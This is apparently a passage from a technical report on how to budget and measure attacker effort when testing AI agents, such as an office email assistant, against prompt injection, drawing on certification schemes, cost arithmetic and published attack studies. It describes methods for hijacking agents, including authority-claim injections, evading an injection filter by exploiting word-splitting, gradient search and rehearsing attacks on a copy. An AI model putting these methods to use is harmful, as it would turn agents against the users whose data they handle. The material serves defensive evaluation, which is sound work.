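They also revise the plan as they learn. Strong isolation between components makes several attacks less promising, and finding a way to run code in an unprivileged process may justify dropping another test to see what further access it gives. Similarly, if testers of version C confirmed that a person checks every payment, they could spend their remaining days on the code-running tool. The German scheme uses the same kind of risk-based sampling, concentrating on the features that are most critical, most exposed or most prone to errors.

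The testers estimate how much effort each attack they find would take a real attacker, in attack-potential points, and the product fails if any attack scores 13 or below. The time the testers took to find the attack doesn't affect the verdict. The two-month expert attack in the earlier example scored exactly 13, so the product would fail. Two months is roughly 40 working days for one person, but the default budget is 25, and some of those days go on checking documents and confirming that the product meets its specification. The laboratory therefore has to find attacks in less time than a real attacker might need, and then estimate how long the attacker would have taken.

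An agent might not qualify for the CSPN. ANSSI refuses products for which it has no established state of the art. It also won't evaluate functions that analyse or detect, such as application firewalls, file filters and intrusion detection, and considers them only as extra places to attack. A filter that looks for injected instructions in email seems to belong in that group. The scheme could still assess the assistant's login system or encrypted storage, but a certificate for those wouldn't cover its weakness to injected instructions, which matters most here.

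### Penetration tests and the tests required of banks

In an ordinary commercial penetration test, the customer and the testing firm agree on the target, the length and how much the testers may know. These tests commonly last from a few days to a few weeks. They usually examine a single system in isolation and look for technical flaws and insecure settings.

Some European banks and other financial firms must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, which simulate a targeted attack on the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack phase. Before that, a separate provider usually spends about four weeks working out who might attack the firm and how. The testers then attack live systems in secret, because staff who knew about the test would be unusually alert.

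The 12 weeks are calendar time. One full-time tester would put in 60 person-days in that time, the most the CSPN allows, and a team would put in more.

A test like this can answer questions that an attack on an isolated copy can't, such as whether, with version C, anyone in the accounts department notices a strange invoice before the money leaves. But if getting one injection to work took the testers ten of their 12 weeks, they would have little time left for the accounts department. Under the banking rules, when testers can't reach the next stage, the firm may, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", which means information or access that lets them carry on. With the assistant, the firm could let the testers issue tool calls themselves, as though an injection had succeeded, and see what the remaining controls stop. That would measure the damage a hijacked agent could do, but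 not how hard the agent is to hijack.

### What a tester's day is worth

Testers are given a leg-up because they are short of time. An attacker can wait a year and ignore the legal and ethical limits that testers work under. A thousand attackers working separately for an hour each would also put in a total of 125 eight-hour days, about twice the largest CSPN budget, though they will spend many of those hours on the same obvious ideas.

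Attackers can also bring tools that took someone else months to build. *AutoPI* reports attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. The benchmark's ready-made injection succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios, while an attacking model already trained on other targets succeeded in 42.6% on its first attempt. A test that started timing at that attempt would record almost no effort, because the attacking model had been trained beforehand.

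Testers may compensate for limited time with design documents, source code, a copy that never blocks them and developers who answer questions. But nobody has a reliable rate for converting this help into attacker time. Suppose that source code makes testers three times as fast. Then 25 days of testing represent 75 days of outside work, which is more than the two months in the CSPN's pass mark. If it makes them only 1.2 times as fast, the same test represents 30 days, which is too few. ANSSI lists access to source code as a reason to change a budget but doesn't say whether to raise or lower it. Either would make sense, since code can shorten a search or give testers much more to read.

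Inside knowledge may save testers less time on agents than on ordinary software. Source code shows which tools the assistant has, what its filters look for and where a person must approve an action. It doesn't show which sentences will trick the model, because that depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a program. Testers with inside knowledge can map the system faster, but they perhaps save very little time on inventing a new deception. Inside knowledge can also narrow the search, since testers who have read about a filter may spend the week on it while an outsider tries something its designers never considered.

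A developer could measure part of this by giving two similar teams the same frozen agent, showing the code to only one team, and comparing how long each takes to break it. With only one team in each condition, though, the result might mostly reflect who was on each team.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose the testers find nothing. If each trial has the same probability $p$ of success and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

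$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$.

| Independent trials, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1% success rate may be too high if attackers can try often. Someone who sends 100 independent emails, each with a 1% chance of working, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

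The invented requirement for version B gave a professional tester two weeks and 1,000 queries, and allowed attacks to succeed in at most 1% of test scenarios. If the tester spends the full two weeks on one scenario and fails, that counts as one trial, however many queries they used, and one failed attack rules out only success rates above 95%. If every scenario gets the full budget, the developer needs 300 scenarios without a successful attack to support the 1% figure. That would take 600 weeks of expert work, or 3,000 person-days, which is fifty times the largest CSPN budget. Human testers can find flaws and show how an agent fails, but they can't establish a rate that low at a price a developer is likely to pay. Automated attackers can run enough trials, but they test only attacks that a machine can generate.

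### Attackers who learn between trials

The bound also assumes that the last trial is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an adaptive attacker tries to make later trials more likely to succeed. Someone might use 299 failed emails to find out exactly what a filter removes, and then write a 300th that works almost every time. If the test had ended after 299 emails, the $3/n$ rule would have put the success rate below about 1%, just before it jumped to nearly 100%. The 299 failures are evidence that this attacker needs at least 300 tries, but they don't limit the success rate after that.

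*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind on an agent much like version B, which could read, search and send email. The defence is a small model that deletes any text addressed to an AI before the agent reads it. Expert attackers could each place one malicious email in the inbox. The agent then received a fixed request to summarise certain messages. An attacker won if the agent sent those summaries to an outsider or sent a particular harmful message.

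The attackers had the source code and a full description of the agent, but not the filter's trained weights. After every submission they saw the agent's actions and which words the filter had deleted, and they could switch the filter off to practise. A stranger writing to a company's assistant would normally see none of this, so one submission in the study was probably a stronger test of the agent than one email from a real attacker. The paper doesn't give the number of attackers or the hours they spent, so nobody can convert the result into expert days.

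Attackers succeeded in 34.37% of submissions without the filter and 2.82% with it. The successes against the filter came from only two strategies. One exploited the way the filter splits words into pieces, and the other avoided addressing the agent with direct instructions. The second worked in one of 360 submissions, or about 0.3%, which Das and colleagues round up to 1%. The 95% upper bound on its success rate would be about 1.3% if the submissions had been independent, but they weren't, because the attackers could refine each email after seeing what happened to the last.

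The share of submissions that succeed also understates what a persistent attacker can do. An attacker who fails with 35 emails and succeeds with the 36th has a success rate of 2.8%, but has broken the agent and can send the 36th email again.

Das and colleagues retrained the filter to resist the word-splitting trick and report a rate of 1.69% for the new version. But they trained it after the challenge had ended, so the attackers could not adapt to it. A fair comparison would need a second challenge with a similar budget.

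### Many attacks, few techniques

Trials may also not be independent because they are too similar. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than one trial. Tests that find attacks have the same problem, because a long list of successful attacks can look thorough even if most of them repeat the same idea.

*AutoPI* measures the variety of an attacker's successful injections against a catalogue of 34 techniques for constructing the injected text. In the AgentDojo tests on Qwen3.6-35B, the attacker with the highest success rate used one technique, a claim of authority, in over 99% of its successful injections. AutoPI's simplest version, which tries each technique in the catalogue in turn, had 230 successes covering 26 techniques. No rival attacker covered more than 22, although one had 788 successes.

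The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because the catalogue that guides its attacks is also used to score their variety. At equal sample sizes, its fuller version has a smaller lead over the best rival, with 22.9 techniques to 20.4, and that rival sometimes scores higher on a measure of diversity that doesn't use the catalogue. The point about repetition holds whichever method produces more varied attacks.

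Leaving out a technique can only make an agent look stronger. If $R_c$ is the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attacks of class $c$, its true robustness is the lowest $R_c$ over all classes $C$, while a test that covers only some classes $S$ finds

$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \ge \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

Including a technique among many others may not test it thoroughly either. *AutoPI* cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one technique. The general attacker had evidently not explored much of that technique.

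Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between depth and breadth. With 529 attempts per scenario, AutoPI broke 67.0% of scenarios by refining one strong injection, and those successes covered 20 techniques. When it swept the catalogue first, it broke only 42.9% of scenarios, but its successes covered 31 techniques. The deeper search is the better use of the budget if the developer wants to know whether a determined attacker can get in. The broader search is more useful for a developer who plans to train the agent on the results, because a model trained on one trick may learn to recognise only that trick.

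When a test covers many techniques and no attack succeeds, the result is harder to interpret. If 300 failed attempts are spread evenly over 34 techniques, each technique gets about nine. The average success rate across techniques is still probably below 1%, but the upper bound for any single technique after nine failures is about 28%, and an attacker who finds the best technique will keep using it.

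## Counting queries, compute and money

Researchers usually report an automated attacker's effort as a number of queries, but two attackers can send the same number and differ greatly in strength. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attacking models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries injections and shifts towards the kinds that work. Two of these models each sent 32,000 queries to the same target, an open model hardened against injection. The one trained by a standard method succeeded on about 5% of single attempts, and the one trained by the paper's new method succeeded on 87%.

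### What a query can mean

Studies differ in what they count as one query. Kurakin and colleagues count the target model's single turn right after it reads the injection, while *AutoPI* counts a complete run of the agent. In *MAFIA* (2026), which covers attacks on agents' memory, one interaction takes 3.8 model calls on average. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) warns against reporting a run with five rounds of feedback as "one query".

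The attacker's own work varies even more. PIMiner, the attack system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), uses a model to write about ten thousand tokens (word fragments) for each attempt, while AutoPI's attacker writes one short line. On the same hardware, an attempt took about 14 seconds of graphics-card time with PIMiner and 0.6 seconds with AutoPI, including the time used by the target. *AutoPI* therefore compares attackers using the same amount of compute, which allowed PIMiner about 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI up to 529.

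Some queries also give the attacker more information than others. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* distinguishes an attacker who can see the target's probability scores from one who sees only its text. If a score rises from 1% to 3%, the attacker knows that a change helped, even though both attempts failed. The attacker built by Kurakin and colleagues got similar feedback, earning 0.4 points out of 1 when the target called the right tool and the rest for the right details, so a near miss scored higher than a complete failure. Someone who emails version B to a real company learns only whether the password-reset code arrives.

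Failed attempts can also expose an attacker, and laboratory tests don't account for that risk. Suppose employees notice and report 1% of malicious emails. An attacker who sends ten emails has about a 90% chance of going unreported, but one who sends 320 has only about a 4% chance.

### Rehearsal on a copy and live attempts

A careful attacker would therefore do most of the testing on a copy of the agent. An attacker targeting an office assistant can rent the same one, plant emails in their own mailbox, watch every tool call and repeat the trial until something works. They then send the victim only the finished email. A requirement should set separate limits for the two kinds of query, for example 1,000 on a copy and five emails to the real mailbox, because a single limit of 1,005 would treat them as interchangeable.

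The copy has to be close to the real product. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) built injections for a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by gradient search, which uses the model's internal numbers to find effective strings of characters. When they tried successful injections on other models, these worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger models from the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Injections in ordinary language may work on other models more often than these strings do. An attacking model can also use skill gained on some targets against new ones, even when a particular injection doesn't work on both, as the attacker in *AutoPI* did.

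Even with a perfect copy, the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask the assistant to do. Hofer and colleagues developed reusable injections on 18 combinations of user task and attacker goal, then tried them on others. Hiding the employee's exact request gave GPT-5 little protection, since the reusable injections succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, compared with 4.5% for injections tailored to a known task. An unfamiliar kind of work gave much more protection, as the reusable injections never succeeded in a travel-booking setting that the researchers had left out of the training set.

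A provider can make rehearsal more expensive by limiting queries or closing accounts. A rate limit mainly costs the attacker time, but a ban costs money. If a query costs $c$ in model fees, an account costs $a$, and the provider closes each account after $m$ queries on average, then the price per query is

$$c + \frac{a}{m}$$

In a hypothetical case, a query costs half a cent and an account costs $20. If the provider closes each account after ten queries, each query costs about $2, and 320 queries cost about $640 instead of $1.60. If the provider needs 1,000 queries to detect the attack, the ban adds only two cents per query. Detection may be hard because a company testing its own assistant before release also sends it hundreds of injections. Neither query fees nor account bans affect an attacker who rehearses on a downloaded model.

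### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues replace the query count with a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A language model with $N$ parameters, or learned numbers, uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token it processes. For $L$ tokens, the cost is about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

An 8-billion-parameter model that processes 250 tokens therefore uses about 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 teraFLOPs.

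They apply this formula to every model that takes part in an attack, including a judge model that decides whether each attempt succeeded. Their cheapest attack puts the harmful request into one of eight ready-made disguises, so each attempt costs one answer from the target and one judgement. A second attack adds the work of another model that rewrites the request after each failure. The third uses gradient search. At each step it tests 128 candidate texts on the target and calculates gradients, which the researchers charge as three more passes. With 100 tokens per candidate and a target of 8 billion parameters, that makes

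$$(128 + 3) \times 2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 100 \approx 210 \text{ teraFLOPs}$$

before the target has written an answer.

The results form a risk-compute curve. For each query limit up to ten, the researchers plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request. An attack stops spending on a request once it succeeds. The compute to 50% risk is the computation at the first plotted point where at least half the requests have succeeded. These are the results for Tulu3-RLVR, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

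| Attack | Compute to 50% risk | Success within ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 504 teraFLOPs | 54% |
| Rewriting by another model | 72 teraFLOPs | 79% |
| Ready-made disguises | 26 teraFLOPs | 90% |

The success rates differ by less than a factor of two, but the computation differs by a factor of almost twenty. The curve also differs between versions of the same model. Tulu3-RLVR comes from the last of several training stages. At an earlier stage, ready-made disguises needed 52 teraFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate, and the other two attacks did not reach it. Ehghaghi and colleagues record such cases as infinite, which means only that ten queries were not enough.

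The compute totals may be unreliable. The researchers give the judge's average input as roughly 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By their formula, an 8-billion-parameter judge needs about 29 teraFLOPs to read 1,800 tokens, which is more than the 26 they report for the entire attack that uses the least compute. The ranking of the attacks by compute seems more reliable, and the running times partly support it. On 200 requests, gradient search took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request, while each of the other attacks took 30 to 60 minutes, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Even gradient search is fast enough that its extra compute would not deter an attacker.

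A FLOP count can also make a large model look more robust than it is. In the study, gradient search needed twenty times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 15 times as much compute to process. Most of the increase would have appeared even if both models had reached 50% risk after the same number of steps.

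These results come from short jailbreak attempts on small models, so the numbers don't apply to the office assistant. An agent rereads its instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results at every step, which makes $L$ much larger. The ranking may still hold. Against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues found that gradient search took about 1.5 hours per run on one graphics card and succeeded in 23% of attempts. A search in which GPT-5 wrote the injections took 0.6 hours and succeeded in 45%, although that time excludes the compute used by GPT-5.

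### Costs that an attacker pays once

Some of an attacker's effort doesn't grow with the number of targets. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on 100 practice cases, with 15 attempts at each case in each of ten rounds, which took 15,000 queries. They then sent ten injections to each of 1,700 test cases, which took another 17,000. Divided among the test cases, the total of 32,000 is about 19 queries per case. Three search methods that started afresh on every case used 44, 48 and 114 queries per case.

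The advantage of the trained attacker depends on the number of cases, $n$, because its queries per case are $15{,}000/n + 10$.

| Cases attacked | Trained attacker, queries per case | Cheapest search, queries per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,010 | 44 |
| 100 | 160 | 44 |
| 444 | 44 | 44 |
| 1,700 | 19 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 44 |

Training would be a waste against a single mailbox, but it is the cheaper method against a product with thousands of customers. It broke nearly every case, while the cheapest search broke about 16%, or roughly one success per 270 queries.

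The same calculation applies to reusable injections, but with a lower threshold. In tests by Hofer and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, GPT-5's search took 2.4 hours to produce a reusable injection and 0.6 hours to produce one for a single task, with nearly equal success rates. A reusable injection therefore saves computing time if the attacker has at least five targets.

An attacker can also reuse what it learns from one target on the next. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash without any stored strategies, and the target resisted 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save a strategy after each success and use it in later scenarios, the target resisted in only 5%. A test that resets the attacker before every scenario can therefore overstate the effort an attack takes.

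The computing time per attempt for a trained attacker thus depends on how many attempts the training is spread over. *AutoPI* estimates that one rival attacker needed 78 hours of graphics-card time for training. That adds 2.8 seconds per attempt over the 99,000 attempts in the experiments, but would add almost five minutes per attempt over 1,000. Someone who downloads the finished attacker, as the AutoPI researchers did, doesn't need to spend this time. Testers should therefore count no training time for any publicly available attacker.

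### What 320 queries cost

Kurakin and colleagues don't report what their full budget of 320 queries cost, but other experiments allow a rough estimate.

Running the target agent accounts for only a small share of an attack's cost. *MAFIA* reports that 300 interactions with an agent on gpt-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, cost about $1.50 at OpenAI's official prices and took about 25 minutes when run one after another. At that rate, 320 queries would cost about $1.60 and take about 27 minutes. Simple tasks can cost even less. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), 460 trials on small commercial models cost 36 cents in total.

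The attacking model costs far more. *Agent Against Agent* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 read about 78 million tokens and wrote 1.6 million to build PIMiner's library of strategies, at an estimated cost of $115. When the AutoPI researchers repeated this phase with another attacking model, they ran the target 633 times. If the original phase took about as many runs, the attacking model cost 18 cents per query, or $58 for 320 queries. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* prices its attacker at 14 cents per million tokens read and 28 cents per million written. If that model could do the same work, the $58 would fall to about $6.

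| Cost of 320 queries | Expensive attacking model | Cheap attacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Attacking model | $58 | $6 |
| Total | about $60 | about $8 |

The cheap model may be a worse attacker. The time an attack takes depends on how much thinking goes into each attempt and how many attempts run at once. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, *AutoPI* reports about two attempts a minute for PIMiner and about 100 for its own attacker. At those speeds, 320 queries take PIMiner 2 hours 40 minutes and *AutoPI*'s attacker a little over three minutes.

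These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. If the target cost twenty times as much to run as gpt-5.4-mini, the total would rise by about $30. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker may use more tokens per query than PIMiner, because its 16 agents exchange notes and each reread a growing history. Even at ten times the estimate, the search would cost $600, less than many firms pay for a day of a security consultant's time.

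The estimate exposes a weakness in the invented requirement for version B, which allowed the attacker 1,000 queries and $5,000 of computing. At about 19 cents per query, 1,000 queries cost $190, so the attacker would reach the query limit with 96% of the money unspent. The full $5,000 would buy about 27,000 queries. The developer should raise the limit to about that number unless there is some other reason to keep it at 1,000, such as evidence that the provider closes accounts quickly.

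### FLOPs, dollars or hours

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count doesn't depend on the graphics card or how efficiently it is used. Graphics-card time depends on both. In the *AutoPI* experiments, a PIMiner attempt took 29 seconds of card time if idle cards counted and about 14 if only the work done counted. FLOPs also put the target, the attacking model and the judge on one scale, and anyone can convert them into energy or money for particular hardware.

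FLOPs are hard to use for a commercial agent, though. Providers rarely publish $N$, so an outside tester can't calculate how many FLOPs a query takes. Attackers also pay by the token, at a price that includes the provider's profit margin and often a discount for text the model has recently read. A FLOP count also leaves out the cost of a banned account and the risk of discovery. FLOPs are most useful for comparing attacks on open models, where everyone can check the calculation.

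A dollar figure can cover model fees, accounts and hired help together, and a criminal would compare it with the expected takings. But attackers can pay different prices for the same work. *Agent Against Agent* puts the out-of-pocket cost of building PIMiner's library at about $20 for someone who already pays for a Claude subscription, because the subscription covers the attacking model. Someone using stolen accounts might pay nothing. A requirement in dollars should therefore use list prices on a stated date, which overstates the cost for some attackers but gives every tester the same budget.

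Neither compute nor money measures inventive effort well. An expert may use only a few cents of computing to come up with a new deception, and doubling the expert's pay doesn't halve the time it takes. Person-hours are the natural measure for this kind of effort, although one person's hour can be worth far more than another's. But person-hours understate the effort in automated attacks, because a person may spend ten minutes starting a search that runs all night.

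A requirement for version B should probably set separate limits on dollars for automated work, hours for a person of stated skill, and live emails. The test report should also record the number of queries, the tokens read and written, and the models involved, so that a developer can recalculate the cost when prices change or a provider starts closing accounts faster.

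## How resistance falls as attackers try harder

An attacker who can run 320 queries for about $60 has little reason to stop after one. The simplest forecast of what the extra tries achieve treats each as an independent draw with the same probability of success, $p$. The chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is then

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 5% after ten tries, 39% after 100 and 80% after 320. Real attacks differ because some scenarios are much harder than others, which slows this rise, and because attackers learn from failures, which speeds it up.

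### Repeating the same attack

The formula overestimated the success rate when CAISI tried each attack 25 times without changing it. From the 57% average on one try, the formula predicts a success rate above 99.99% after 25 tries, but CAISI measured 80%.

The formula fails here because 57% is an average over five attacker goals. If attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four of the goals and never on the fifth, the average for one try would be 57%. After 25 tries, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded on those four goals but still not on the fifth, so the average would be 80%. CAISI's actual rates may have been less extreme, but it reports a low rate for the goal of stealing files and demanding a ransom.

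The same error appears whenever scenarios differ. If $p_i$ is the success rate per try in scenario $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ scenarios, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

The left side is the share of scenarios that the attacker can expect to break after $k$ tries. The right side is the forecast from the average rate, which is too high unless every scenario has the same rate. Extra tries are mostly wasted on scenarios that the attacker would have broken anyway. For repeated attacks, a developer therefore needs to know the rate in each scenario, and above all how many scenarios have a rate near zero.

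### Competitions and automated search in 2025

Few attackers would send the same text 25 times. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed to find new attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that over 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and that they got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour.

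The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single query produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Ten queries raised that share to nearly 100% for most models, and within 100 queries nearly all agents had failed on most behaviours. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a 40% success rate on one query becomes 99% after ten.

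Those models are now old. Every query in the replay was an attack that had already worked on some model, and the competitors had made about 29 attempts for each success. The figure of ten queries therefore leaves out the effort of finding an attack, and shows only how little effort an attacker needs once somebody else has collected working attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo with an automated search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded, for up to 800 queries per scenario. They also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the search and the participants attacked, the search broke 69%, and the participants together broke all of them. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

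The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, but the remaining scenarios were still vulnerable, and people broke all of them. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and expected several parallel runs to do better. The human result already benefited from multiple attempts, because it counted the best result from possibly hundreds of people.

Their competition also shows how misleading the success rate per submission can be. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Shorter attacks scored more points, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked counted as another success.

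### Many successes in a few scenarios

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, larger competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so they had much more information than a stranger emailing the office assistant would.

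Attackers in the study by Dziemian and colleagues succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on every model the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The researchers conclude that even the more robust models remain susceptible to sustained attack.

The total can grow steadily even when participants break few new scenarios, because repeat successes in a scenario count as much as the first. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts that they would break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose their own targets, so uneven attention probably explains part of the difference, and differences in difficulty would explain the rest.

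The overall figure of 0.5% would therefore be of little use to the developer of version B of the office assistant, which can send email. The developer needs to know whether forwarding a password-reset code is more like the 13 scenarios in which an attack succeeded or the 24 in which none did.

Effort was also uneven among the attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One participant wrote every attack in the largest group, which worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios (a count that includes four from an earlier round). Without that participant, the competition might have produced nearly as many attempts but noticeably fewer successful ones.

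### Sixteen agents with 320 queries

Kurakin and colleagues controlled the attacker's effort more tightly than a competition can. They used Gemini to write 249 simulated tools in 53 fields, such as banking, tutoring and health tracking. From these they built 100 scenarios, each pairing a user's task in one field with an attacker's goal in an unrelated one. In their example, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record particular blood-pressure and heart-rate readings. The injection is in the result of the last tool call the user's task requires.

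The attack succeeds only if the agent's next turn calls the tool the attacker intended, with every number exact and any text almost identical to what the attacker wanted. An agent that records a false heart rate different from the attacker's number counts as having resisted, although the attacker has clearly influenced it.

The attacker consists of eight pairs of agents, and each pair starts from a suggested strategy. Each agent can make up to 20 queries, for a total of 320. Agents can see the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another, and the search stops as soon as any agent succeeds. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted. The column headings name the attacking model and its query limit.

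| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
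| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

More queries helped the attacker against every target that still had much resistance. The resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, fell from 34% after 150 queries to 10% after 320. The last three targets in the table, whose weights anyone can download, had almost no resistance left after 150 queries.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 100 scenarios, a measured 66% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 75%. Kurakin and colleagues also report both 11% and 17% for the same pairing, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash.

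Because the goals were mostly harmless, an attacker who wants version C to run a malicious program may succeed less often than the table indicates. But attackers can also do harm by combining ordinary steps. A ransomware attack, for example, can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are all routine tasks. Forwarding an email looks just as ordinary, so the results may apply better to version B than to the most dangerous actions of version C.

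The goals could also make the models look more robust than they are. An injected request to record someone's blood pressure may stand out when the user's task is to book a tutor. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the user's task, such as marking an urgent email as read while sorting the inbox. Nobody has run the same search on both kinds of goal, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

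The figures probably understate the resistance of a product built on Gemini 4 Argon, because they were measured with Google's outer filters switched off. The attacking Gemini models had no safety filters either. Google might block some requests from an outsider who rents Gemini 4 Argon to write injections, so that outsider might be a weaker attacker than the one in the table.

In a smaller experiment that left the target's filters on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 queries for each, and succeeded in six (7.5%). It had succeeded against the same model in 89% of the main scenarios, with 150 queries for each and no filters. The smaller number of queries accounts for part of the gap, since 25 queries would have been enough in about 31% of the main scenarios if the chance of success per query had been constant. The rest could come from the filters, AgentDojo's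 more harmful goals or something else about its scenarios. Running the same search on the same scenarios with and without the filters would show what they contribute.

### Skill as a separate resource

Each row of the table shows the effect of a better attacker with the same number of queries. Averaged over the seven targets, resistance was 42% against each of the two older Flash models, 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 23% against Gemini 4 Argon.

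A weaker attacker can sometimes make up for its lack of skill with more queries. Assuming a constant chance of success per query, Gemini 3.8 Flash would need about 510 queries to do as much damage to a copy of itself as Gemini 4 Argon did with 150. It would need only about 240 to match Argon's results against Gemini 3.6 Flash. There is no estimate for attacks on Gemini 4 Argon because Gemini 3.8 Flash had no successes against it. The number of extra queries needed therefore depends on the target, and seems to rise with the target's strength. A developer who tests a robust agent with a mediocre attacker can't correct for that by running the attacker twice as long.

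Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon's attacking agents checked one another's results more often and focused sooner on promising attempts. The model was also better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task and at rewording injections that had raised suspicion.

They suggest that skill at prompt injection correlates with skill at other kinds of hacking. They compare five attacking models' success at injection with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Gemini 4 Argon was far ahead on both, but the match was looser among the other four. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, yet the two were about equally good at injection. A hacking score may help a developer choose an attacking model, but five models are too few to convert one measure into the other.

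Experience also affects an attacker's skill, as Gemini 4 Argon showed by doing better when it saved its strategies. The full set of runs against Gemini 3.8 Flash adds a weaker attacker and a third condition, in which the attacker uses a fixed collection of strategies gathered in attacks on an older Gemini. The table shows the target's resistance at 150 queries.

| Attacker | No stored strategies | Ready-made collection | Saves its own as it goes |
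|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The ready-made collection helped the weaker attacker considerably but barely helped the stronger one, Gemini 4 Argon, perhaps because it could work out most of those strategies unaided. Both gained much more from what they had learned about this target. The order of the scenarios therefore matters when an attacker keeps its notes, since it has more experience by the hundredth scenario than it had at the first. A developer could report the results for the last 20 scenarios separately, because by then the attacker is more like someone who has already broken into a few copies of the assistant.

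In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, people were stronger attackers than automated methods. By July 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that seemed to be stronger than people. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained by attacking a varied group of defending models, which were learning to resist it at the same time. This training used about as much compute as OpenAI spends on the final training stages of a flagship model.

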